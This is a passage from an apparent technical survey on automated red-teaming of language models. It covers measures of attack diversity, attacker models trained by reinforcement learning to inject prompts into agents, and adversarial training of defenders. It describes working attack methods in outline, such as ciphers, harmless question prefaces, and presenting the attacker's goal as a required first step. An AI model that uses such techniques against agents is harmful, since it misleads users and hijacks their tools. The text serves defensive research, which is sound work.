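Coverage is the share of strategies on a fixed list that produced at least one successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis use a list of 34 techniques, such as authority claims, encoding and fictional framing, which they divide into 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes an attack for each sub-technique and revises the ones that fail.

With up to 529 attempts per scenario, AutoPI broke 42.9% of the AgentDojo scenarios and covered 31 of the 34 techniques. When the same attacker model instead used its attempts to rewrite one strong attack, it broke 67.0% of the scenarios but covered only 20 techniques, so a developer who chose between these two data sets by success rate would pick the less varied one.

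Coverage doesn't include strategies that aren't on the list, and every strategy on a short list is soon covered. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) covered all 12 of its strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. After that, a count of strategies can't show whether the set is becoming more varied. The study also counts combinations of strategy and type of risk, which take longer to cover.

A larger set will also cover more strategies just because it is larger. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than in the full sets, where AutoPI covered 31 techniques and PIMiner 22. A developer can calculate such averages with the formula for $\mathrm{ASR}(N)$ from a stored log, letting $R$ be the number of strategies on the list, $M$ the number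 of successful attacks, and $w_i$ the number of successful attacks that use strategy $i$.

AutoPI also had an advantage because it wrote its attacks from the same list that the researchers used to score them. On embedding measures, which don't depend on the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI with all scenarios included. AutoPI led only after the researchers left out the scenarios that AgentDojo's standard attack already broke.

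### How the contest's attacks became 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues built their list of strategies from the attacks themselves. Gemini 3 Flash described up to eight strategies in each submission to their public contest, which produced over 150,000 descriptions. The researchers computed embeddings of the descriptions and sorted them into nearly 1,000 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Gemini 3 Flash then read ten random members of each group and named it, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the names into a short list. The researchers inspected this list by hand, settled on 27 strategies, and assigned them to all of the contest's attempts.

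The number 27 therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided the attacks. The strategies also overlap, since the average attempt used four of them, and in about half of all attempts the attacker argued that the harmful action was justified. This overlap makes it hard to tell which strategy caused a success. Success rates for 24 of the 27 strategies are between 3.0% and 4.3%. The exceptions are redefining words and switching languages, at 1.9% each, and emotional appeals, at 1.6%. The list is still useful for comparing two sets of attacks if the developer labels both the same way.

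### Early methods for producing varied attacks

One early approach, Hong and colleagues' 2024 curiosity reward, encourages novelty by penalizing attacks that resemble ones from earlier batches. It has the weaknesses of whichever similarity measure it uses. When Beutel and colleagues reran the method, its attacks scored higher on diversity than those of an attacker trained only for success, but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

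Rainbow Teaming, from the same year, uses a grid with types of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. The search tries to fill every cell with a working attack, so one very successful trick can't crowd out the rest. With ten risks and ten styles, it would look for 100 different combinations. But people have to choose the rows and columns, so the search isn't aimed at styles they didn't think of.

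Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to get varied attacks with less manual planning. They used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. First, a language model wrote many goals, each with a criterion for success. The attacker then received a goal and a simple example of an attack, and earned rewards for meeting the criterion and staying fairly close to the example. Because the examples differed, rewarding the attacker for staying close to them discouraged it from using the same attack for every goal.

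During training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it also earned a reward for differing in style from the most similar earlier attempt. The researchers multiplied the rewards together, so success alone couldn't make up for repetition. These are the results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
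|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt per goal in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, five attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks had almost ten times the style diversity. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the curiosity reward's success rate had a margin of 42 points. The attackers trained with several attempts produced the harmful content they had been assigned only 3% of the time. They mostly got some harmful content regardless of the assignment, so much of the variety in the assigned goals was not reflected in the attacks.

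WildTeaming, also from 2024, got its variety by mining the jailbreak tactics that real users had tried on chatbots. This can supply ideas that an attacker model wouldn't have, but the collection can still go out of date. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) reran prompts from WildJailbreak, the data set that came out of WildTeaming. The prompts succeeded 44% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4.

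### Retraining the target and rewriting the attack program

Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues' method, makes old tricks stop working. An attacker trains against a target for a while, and the developer then trains the target to refuse the prompts that succeeded. The attacker goes back to its original weights and starts again on the repaired target, where its earlier tricks no longer earn a reward. The developer keeps the successful prompts from every round for the final training set. In the experiments, diversity stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the retraining added only 6% to the running time. (Self-play takes this idea further by training both models continuously.)

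AutoRISE, the method of Gautam and colleagues, has a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks. In each cycle, the agent reads detailed results from the previous one, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, and edits the program. The new version runs for five minutes, and three judge models from different developers vote on each response. The agent keeps the edit only if it improves this score:

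$$S=0.6\,r+0.1\,d+0.1\,n+0.1\,c+0.1\,t$$

Here $r$ is the success rate per attempt, $d$ the average embedding distance, and $n$ the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the last three cycles. The share of harm categories with at least three successes is $c$, and the share of targets broken at least once is $t$.

Attacks succeeded more often when an agent could change more of the program. In the later cycles of a test against GPT-4.1, an agent that could only adjust numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate. An agent that could also add attack templates averaged 64%, and one that could change anything averaged 79%. The last agent invented eight new ways of building attacks, most of which imitated official documents such as incident reports.

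The two main runs still produced narrow sets of attacks. In the run against moderately robust models, three techniques accounted for 90% of the successes. In the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two techniques accounted for 97%. One taught the target a cipher, and the other put a long series of harmless questions and answers before the harmful request.

The formula helps to explain this, because no term rewards the number of techniques, and a gain of ten percentage points in success outweighs the loss of half the possible score for embedding distance. An old trick can also count as new again after three cycles without use. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind directly addresses the missing reward for techniques by rewarding the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new techniques rather than new wordings.

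### Comparing the variety of human and model-written attacks

A strategy list also lets a developer check what an attacker model leaves out compared with skilled people. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Take the successful attacks from a fair contest between people and the model, and draw an equal number from each side. Limit how many come from any one person, because Nasr and colleagues warn that some contestants may keep resubmitting.
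2. Mix the attacks and label them all blind using one list, with an extra category for strategies that aren't on it.
3. Calculate the share of the human strategies that the model also used successfully.
4. Calculate the share again, giving each strategy a weight based on how often it succeeded for people.

If $H$ is the set of strategies that worked for people, $M$ the set that worked for the model, and $w_s$ the weight of strategy $s$, the weighted coverage is

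$$C=\frac{\sum_{s\in H\cap M}w_s}{\sum_{s\in H}w_s}$$

In an invented example, people succeeded with all 27 strategies on a list, and the model succeeded with nine of them. For simplicity, each attack has one main strategy.

| Strategies | Number | Human attempts | Human successes | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model also succeeded with them | 9 | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |
| Only people succeeded, usual success rate | 17 | 1,980 | 52 | 2.6% |
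| Only people succeeded, rare but effective | 1 | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The model covers 9 of the 27 strategies, or 33%. But those nine account for 240 of the 300 human successes, so coverage weighted by successes is 80%. The model's attacks would make a reasonable first training set against the attacks people currently use.

But the number of successes partly depends on which strategies are popular. Coverage falls to 30% if we weight each strategy by its success rate per attempt and assume that strategies in the same row have equal rates. This figure better indicates what may happen after training, when the popular strategies stop working and people turn to others. Eight successes in 20 attempts is a small sample, but the developer should still have someone write more attacks of that kind before training.

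Errors in the labels can make coverage look too high. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each attack three times and usually accepted a label if two of the three agreed. A single round of labeling had a precision of 0.89 for sub-techniques, so about one label in nine was wrong. At that rate, 1,000 labels would include around 110 errors, enough to make many unused strategies look covered. It's safer to require at least three attacks before counting a strategy as covered, and to check borderline cases by hand. The labeling model's safety filter also blocked 5% of the requests, so a developer should check whether it blocks one side's attacks more often than the other's.

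### Whether more varied attacks produce stronger defenders

Yun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained copies of four small models, each copy on 1,024 prompts from one attack method, and then attacked every copy with prompts from all the methods. These are the average shares of attacks that the copies resisted.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
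| Reinforcement learning for success only | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet, which samples prompts in proportion to their reward | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The novelty reward, which was based on embedding distance, made almost no difference to the defenders. Active Attacks produced prompts from more harm categories, and its defenders were much stronger. This suggests that harm categories are a better guide than embedding distance, but four methods are too few to establish it. Active Attacks also forces the attacker to find harder prompts, which could explain part of the improvement.

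The paper's headline figures come from a test in which each method attacked a defender trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on plain GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on Active Attacks prompts. Both the attacker and the defender differ between the two figures, so they don't show an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, although the abstract presents them that way. They're still good evidence that the Active Attacks prompts covered nearly everything in the GFlowNet set, while the GFlowNet prompts missed many of the attacks that Active Attacks found.

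The benefit extended to much larger defenders. Yun and colleagues collected prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and a target of the same size, then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on them. The model resisted 99.3% of attacks after training on the Active Attacks prompts and 70.5% after training on the GFlowNet prompts. A weak attacker's data can therefore be much more useful if it is varied. But the test attacks came from equally small attackers, and the published examples are mostly plain harmful questions, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a strong attacker.

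The evidence for prompt injections is weaker. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set that included attacks from a success-driven attacker, most of which followed two templates. The success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, though the first figure seems to describe the model before any adversarial training. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the narrow training set still helped overall.

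In a second experiment, He and colleagues rewarded the attacker for strategies that a growing catalog of earlier ones couldn't explain. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five phases and tested it on another family of attacks it hadn't seen. With the reward, the test attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the first phase's defender and 20% against the last's. Without it, their success rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the two last-phase defenders differed by only five percentage points, and the first-phase defender trained without the reward already did as well as the best one trained with it.

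*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that new jailbreaks are largely combinations of skills that appeared in earlier ones, and that a larger catalog of skills explains more of the new jailbreaks. Training on varied combinations of these skills made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns. The paper concludes that the range of skills matters, not just the amount of data. If so, training on a weaker attacker's attacks could protect against some attacks that the attacker couldn't have put together itself, as long as the training set included the skills they combine.

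Gaps in training can also affect large commercial models unexpectedly. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's report that training Claude to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that users pasted. A list of techniques wouldn't have revealed this gap, because it concerned where the instructions appeared, not how the attacker phrased them. A developer should therefore count the places where attacks appear as well as the strategies they use.

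None of these experiments tests whether a higher Vendi score or a lower self-BLEU predicts a stronger defender. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on AutoPI's attacks either, so the value of covering 31 techniques instead of 20 is still unknown. To measure it, a developer would need training sets that cover different numbers of techniques but are the same size and have attacks that succeed equally often against the defender. Otherwise the more varied set might produce a better defender only because its attacks were stronger.

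## Training a small model to attack stronger ones

Small models can learn to attack, which is a serious objection to the idea that an attacker's general ability limits what it can find. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals but didn't train them to attack, so their capability-gap curve describes only models without that training. Several teams have since trained small models specifically to write attacks. One of these, a model with 4 billion parameters, had no successes against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra before training and broke 45% of the test scenarios within ten attempts afterward.

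### How an attacker learns from its successes

These teams mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The attacker receives a goal, such as making an email assistant forward a password, and writes a group of $K$ different attacks. The developer tries each one on the target and gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Each attack then gets a score called its advantage:

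$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. If one attack in a group of eight works, that attack has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed attack has one of about −0.38. The attacker then writes new groups of attacks, and the process repeats. This training requires only the target's outputs, so outsiders can do it too.

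If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack works with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

| Success rate per attempt | Informative groups of eight |
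|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

An attacker therefore learns fastest from a target that it beats about half the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 1,000 calls to the target for each informative group. Larger groups don't help much, because a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to be informative as a group of 8 but also takes eight times as many calls. If the attacker never succeeds, training can't start, which Yin and colleagues call the cold-start problem.

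### Making the most of rare successes

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an attacker. Plain GRPO raised its success rate to about 60% against a copy of the same model but left it near zero against models with defenses. Their method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. An attack earns full reward for beating both and partial reward for beating one. The easy target provides rewards early in training, and occasionally a trick that works on it also works on the robust target. Wen and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model because it kept the attacker from specializing.

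RL-Hammer was tested on InjecAgent, a fairly simple benchmark in which the target has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. With one attack per goal, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% of the time against GPT-5. The untrained attacker scored 0% on both. Training took 40 passes through 310 goals with eight attacks per goal, or about 99,000 attacks, and each attack had to be sent to every target.

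RL-Hammer's attackers often failed against models they hadn't trained against. One trained against GPT-5-mini beat it 92% of the time but never beat the full GPT-5. Another trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% of the time against GPT-5. Each attacker also tended to use the same template for every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could reuse the template without the attacker.

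Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that plain GRPO makes poor use of rare successes. The attacker copies the first few wordings that work and stops trying others, and the many failures outweigh the few successes in each update. PISmith gives the attacker a bonus for less predictable text whenever its output becomes too uniform. While successes are rare, it also gives them extra weight, for example five times the usual weight.

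The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore injections. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the extra weight raised this to 9%, adding only the bonus raised it to 57%, and using both raised it to 87%. So the attacker improved mainly by continuing to explore, and the extra weight helped much only when it did.

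That attacker trained on 100 question-answering examples. Adding 200 examples from two other data sets raised its success rate from 87% to 99%. In a separate test with GPT-5-nano as the target, broader training data raised ASR@10 on AgentDojo from 38% to 75%. The larger training sets were also more varied, so it's unclear whether size or variety helped more.

PISmith still needs an occasional success to learn from. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) avoids this requirement by also rewarding promising failures. GPT-4o-mini compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective, so the attacker can learn even from a group of attacks that all failed. A 1.5-billion-parameter attacker trained this way broke 58% of AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best fixed template, but only 11% on GPT-5-nano.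 The method's weakness is that GPT-4o-mini can only guess what would work on a target that has resisted every attack so far.

Developers can also give an attacker much more detailed feedback on their own models. For its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI let the attacker test drafts in a simulator that returned the agent's full actions and reasoning, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. But OpenAI's attacker was a frontier model, so its success doesn't show that a small model could use the same feedback well.

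### Training against a sequence of targets

By September 2026, RL-Hammer and PISmith no longer worked against the newest models. Yin and colleagues used PISmith to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and against GPT-5.6-Terra, the more robust of the two. Both resulting attackers scored 0%. RL-Hammer's method, with a Llama model as the easy target, also scored 0% against both GPT models.

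Yin and colleagues then trained a single attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Each stage started with the attacker from the previous stage, and only the target changed. They tested the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection scenarios that involve GitHub projects, shopping and daily life.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR per attempt | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
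| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the attacker's ability, because the test included the 180 GitHub scenarios it had trained on. On the other 380 scenarios, the final attacker's ASR@10 was about 93% against Luna and 39% against Terra.

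An easy first target isn't enough to prepare an attacker for stronger models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both small, old models, but only training on GPT-5-nano prepared the attacker for Luna. The paper's sample attacks suggest why. After training on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker wrote loud orders to cancel the user's task, which robust models have learned to reject. After training on GPT-5-nano, it kept the user's task and presented its own goal as a required first step. Its attacks became calmer in the later stages and, by the end, shorter. Training on a fragile target can therefore teach an attacker methods that fail on stronger models, just as it can fill a training set with crude attacks.

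Before each stage, the developer can check with little compute whether the attacker can ever beat the next target. The developer stops updating the attacker, runs it against that target, and starts training only if some attacks work. Yin and colleagues did this for Terra with ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub scenarios. The attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The attacker that had also trained against Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and at least once in 6.1% of scenarios, which was enough to get training started.

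Those two percentages show how few informative groups an attacker needs. The 6.1% corresponds to 11 scenarios with about 34 successes in total, or roughly three in every ten attempts. Nearly every group of eight in those scenarios would be informative, but hardly any in the other 169 would be, so about 6% of all groups would be informative. Putting the average success rate of 1.9% into the formula gives 14%, which is too high because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. A developer should therefore count the scenarios with at least one success rather than use the average.

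After 1,800 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 0.2%, but even then only about 1.3% of groups would be informative. A developer who gets this result should look for an easier intermediate target before starting a long training run.

### Success against models the attacker hadn't trained on

Yin and colleagues then tested the final attacker on six models that it had not trained against. Before training, the attacker broke 0.2% of the scenarios on Muse Spark 1.2 and none on the other five. These are its ASR@10 results after training.

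| Target | All scenarios | GitHub | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defense | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

These attacks transferred much better than RL-Hammer's often did. The attacker did about as well against GPT-6-Luna as against Terra, its last training target. But against GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-flash, it did far better in the GitHub scenarios than in the shopping ones. Some of its skill is evidently specific to the kind of task it trained on, so a developer should train it on every kind of task the defender will perform.

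The SecOPD result is striking because that defense had already withstood a trained attacker. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on inputs that contain injections. For each word or part of a word the model writes, the method checks how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. Training then encourages the parts of the response that serve the user and discourages those that follow the injection. A PISmith attacker trained directly against SecOPD succeeded on 9.0% of examples within ten attempts, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defense of this kind.

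The 9.0% and 87.1% come from different benchmarks. Peng and colleagues used text-only tasks and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models each marked it a success three times, while AgentDyn involves tools. Fixed attacks succeeded against SecOPD 1.3% of the time in Peng and colleagues' test and 3.6% of the time on AgentDyn, so AgentDyn may be somewhat easier to attack, but that difference seems too small to explain most of the gap between 9.0% and 87.1%. A more likely explanation is that the PISmith attacker started from scratch and had too few successes to learn from. If so, the 9.0% is low partly because the attacker's training was hard to get started, which made the defense look stronger than it was.

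Yin and colleagues' attacker stayed effective after its target model was updated. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised its ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta released version 1.3 on September 2 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026) and, according to Verdict, cited increased resistance to adversarial inputs. With no further training, the attacker still broke 73.9% of scenarios on the new version.

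The update cut the success rate of the attacker that had never trained on Muse Spark by over a third, from 35.5% to 22.0%, but cut that of the attacker trained on version 1.2 by only about a tenth. An outsider who has trained an attacker against one version may therefore keep most of the benefit when the developer releases the next. The developer can likewise start from the old attacker instead of repeating the whole sequence.

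The attacker's success also transferred to AgentDojo, where it hadn't trained. Its ASR@10 against Terra was 29.9% overall, but 91.4% in the Slack scenarios and 17.7% in the office ones. Giving Terra more time to reason, by raising its reasoning setting from low to high, reduced ASR@10 on AgentDyn only from 48.4% to 43.6%. This was a much smaller effect than Zaremba and colleagues often found with OpenAI's o1 models.

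Yin and colleagues did not train their attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, because it was too expensive. The attacker already succeeded against Sol in 16.7% of the GitHub scenarios, well above the 6.1% at which the Terra stage started, so another stage of training would probably work, but nobody has reported trying it.

An outside test had more mixed results. Damianakis and Psounis found that Climbing the Hill kept its lead against Qwen3.6-35B when every attacker had the same computing budget. Against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI, which requires no training, had a success rate 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. Budgets weren't equalized in that second comparison, and AutoPI used a 35-billion-parameter attacker. Still, the result suggests that special training doesn't always make up for a smaller model or a less systematic search.

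### Attackers that learn from written notes

An attacker can also improve without any change to its weights. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which improves the attacker by updating its library of written strategies. After each batch of attacks, a model reviews the successes and failures and updates the library, including notes on when each strategy fails. For each new scenario, another model selects up to three relevant strategies, and the attacker then makes up to ten attempts. The attacker also receives a summary of what worked earlier in the same batch.

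Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker on 21 scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that PIMiner hadn't used to build its library. It succeeded in 76.2% of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1, but in only one of the 21 against Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 is a newer model than Opus 4.5 from the same developer, so whether an attacker is generally more or less capable than its target doesn't by itself determine whether it succeeds.

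PIMiner's notes can help weaker attackers. When Wang and colleagues gave the notes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. A developer could therefore have a strong model write the notes once and a cheap model reuse them.

On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith against one of three small OpenAI models and worse against the other two. Building PIMiner's library cost about $20 in calls to the target models, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning can cost over $100 for a target such as GPT-5. The $20 excludes the cost of running the attacker, which is substantial with a model like Opus 4.7.

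### A ceiling set by the supply of targets

In these experiments, the same small model reached an ASR@10 of 0%, 1.6% or 45.0% against Terra, depending only on the targets it had trained against. There is still a capability ceiling, but the model's progress depended less on its general ability than on always having a next target that it could occasionally beat.

Developers usually have plenty of such targets, including earlier versions of the defender, smaller models from the same family and copies saved partway through safety training. The partly trained copies seem especially promising because a developer could save them at small steps in robustness, but none of these experiments tried them. If the defender is much more robust than any other available model, a sequence is harder to build, and the attacker may stop improving before it can beat the defender.

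A low success rate for an untrained attacker is therefore very weak evidence of robustness. To find out how well small models can attack a defender, a developer has to train one and make sure it succeeds often enough to learn. OpenAI's GPT-Red keeps the difficulty suitable for learning by training against defenders that also improve, but this method is much more expensive.

A small model's general ability may still limit how strong a target it can learn to attack. Yin and colleagues trained attackers of only one size, so they didn't test whether a larger model would get further with the same targets. The tasks were also narrow, because the attacker only had to write a single piece of text to bring about an action that someone else had chosen. A small model might not learn to build a convincing software project or manipulate a target over a long conversation, however good the sequence of targets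 it trains against.

The attackers also had information that an outsider would often lack. Their instructions included the user's exact request, the goal and the place where the text would appear. The final attacker's sample attack restates the request almost word for word, but someone who plants text on a public web page rarely knows what the user will ask. A defender trained on these attacks might learn to distrust only text that repeats the user's request, and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

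The evidence also comes mostly from one family of benchmarks, since AgentDyn builds on AgentDojo. Yin and colleagues tested only prompt injections, but Wen and colleagues tried RL-Hammer on jailbreaks, where it succeeded 99% of the time against GPT-4o and 97% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models can learn to write jailbreaks too, but both targets are now old, and nobody has shown that using a sequence of targets works as well for jailbreaks on current models.

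Yin and colleagues suggest using their attacker for adversarial training but didn't train a defender on its attacks. In Damianakis and Psounis's test, nearly all of the attacker's successful attacks appealed to authority, so one attacker would probably produce a strong but repetitive training set. Wen and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds can produce different strategies. A developer could therefore train several small attackers, check that their strategies differ, and combine their attacks.

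## Training the defender on fixed attacks or on attacks made as it learns

A developer can train the defender on a fixed set of collected attacks, or keep an attacker running during training so that it always attacks the current version of the defender. The second method takes more compute, and a formula helps explain when the extra compute is worthwhile.

### The worst attack and the worst attack found

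In its ideal form, adversarial training is a minimax problem, in which the developer looks for the defender that does best when it faces the worst possible attack. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training of image classifiers on this idea. The same formula works for a language model:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(x)} L(\theta;a,y)\Big]$$

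Here $\theta$ is the defender's parameters, $x$ is a task, $y$ is the response the defender should give, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all attacks the developer wants to guard against in that task. The loss $L$ is high when the defender's response to attack $a$ is far from $y$. The objective has the same structure as in latent adversarial training, except that the inner maximization is over inputs instead of changes to the activations.

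Nobody can carry out the inner maximization for text, because $\mathcal{A}(x)$ includes everything that would fit in an email or a chat window. The developer has to use the worst attack that the attacker can find, $\hat a$, which falls short of the true maximum by some gap $g$:

$$L(\theta;\hat a,y)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(x)}L(\theta;a,y)-g$$

Training lowers the left-hand side. This can happen because the worst possible attack has become less harmful, which is what the developer wants, or because $g$ has grown, so the attacker no longer finds the attacks that work. Suppose that role-play works against a defender 60% of the time and ciphers work 70% of the time, but the attacker can only write role-play. Training might reduce the success rate of role-play to 2% and leave ciphers at 70%. The success rate of the worst attack found would then fall from 60% to 2%, while the worst possible attack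 would be as bad as before.

A second problem with a fixed attack set is that each training update changes the defender. Even if the set contained the worst attacks on the defender at the start, others may become the worst as training continues.

### One-step and multi-step attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the classifier mislabels it. The cheapest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

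$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's loss, and the attack moves every value in that direction by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the same range of changes more thoroughly by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

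Classifiers trained on one-step attacks became very good at resisting them, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2017) showed that this robustness was misleading. The classifier had learned to make its own gradient less informative, so the single step no longer led to a harmful change, although harmful changes still existed. One-step attacks calculated on a different model fooled the classifier more often than attacks calculated on the classifier itself. In the formula, training had increased $g$.

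Madry and colleagues trained on PGD attacks instead. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) says the resulting models resisted both one-step and multi-step attacks. But *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) says this training often takes about ten times as much computation as training on one-step attacks.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) then showed that one-step training could work after all if each attack started from a random point near the original picture. But with a poor choice of step size or training schedule, accuracy against PGD could suddenly fall to 0%, even on the training pictures, a failure Wong and colleagues called *catastrophic overfitting*. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around the 13th pass through the data. Accuracy against a ten-step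 attack collapsed while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped, so anyone who measured only the one-step attack would have seen an improvement. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training as a baseline for methods meant to prevent it.

Wong and colleagues dealt with this by running PGD on a small batch at regular intervals and stopping training when accuracy against it dropped. A language model developer can similarly test the defender at regular intervals on a small sample of attacks from a stronger attacker than the one used in training. If the stronger attacker starts to succeed more often while the training attacker succeeds less, the defender is probably overfitting.

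Training on weak attacks can protect image classifiers. One-step attacks from a random starting point are weak, but they gave real protection when the training was set up carefully. However, those attacks were recalculated for the current classifier at every update, while a fixed attack set doesn't change as the defender learns. The comparison with language models is also loose, because most attacker models don't use the defender's gradient. A language model is more likely to overfit by learning to recognize patterns in the attacker's writing, as BERT did with machine-written endings in SWAG.

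### Adaptive attacks on language models trained with prepared attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested three defenses that train a language model on attacks prepared in advance. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. All three used training attacks generated with a mixture of simple rules and automated optimization.

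AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search raised this to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests. The attacker also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, where it had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. Most of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator.

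Nasr and colleagues fault fixed attack sets for being small and unable to cover everything an attacker might write. They conclude that training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimized inside the training loop, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

These results are strong evidence that a low success rate on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a model will fare against a determined opponent. They are weaker evidence that the training achieved nothing, because the 2% and the 96% differ in the number of attempts as well as in whether the attacks were adaptive. The same kind of search also beat some undefended models every time, so it would be fairer to measure a defense by how many more queries the search needs to beat it. A defense that raises the number from ten to 500 would stop many casual attackers but would still count as a complete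 failure in these tests.

### Experiments in which synthetic attacks helped

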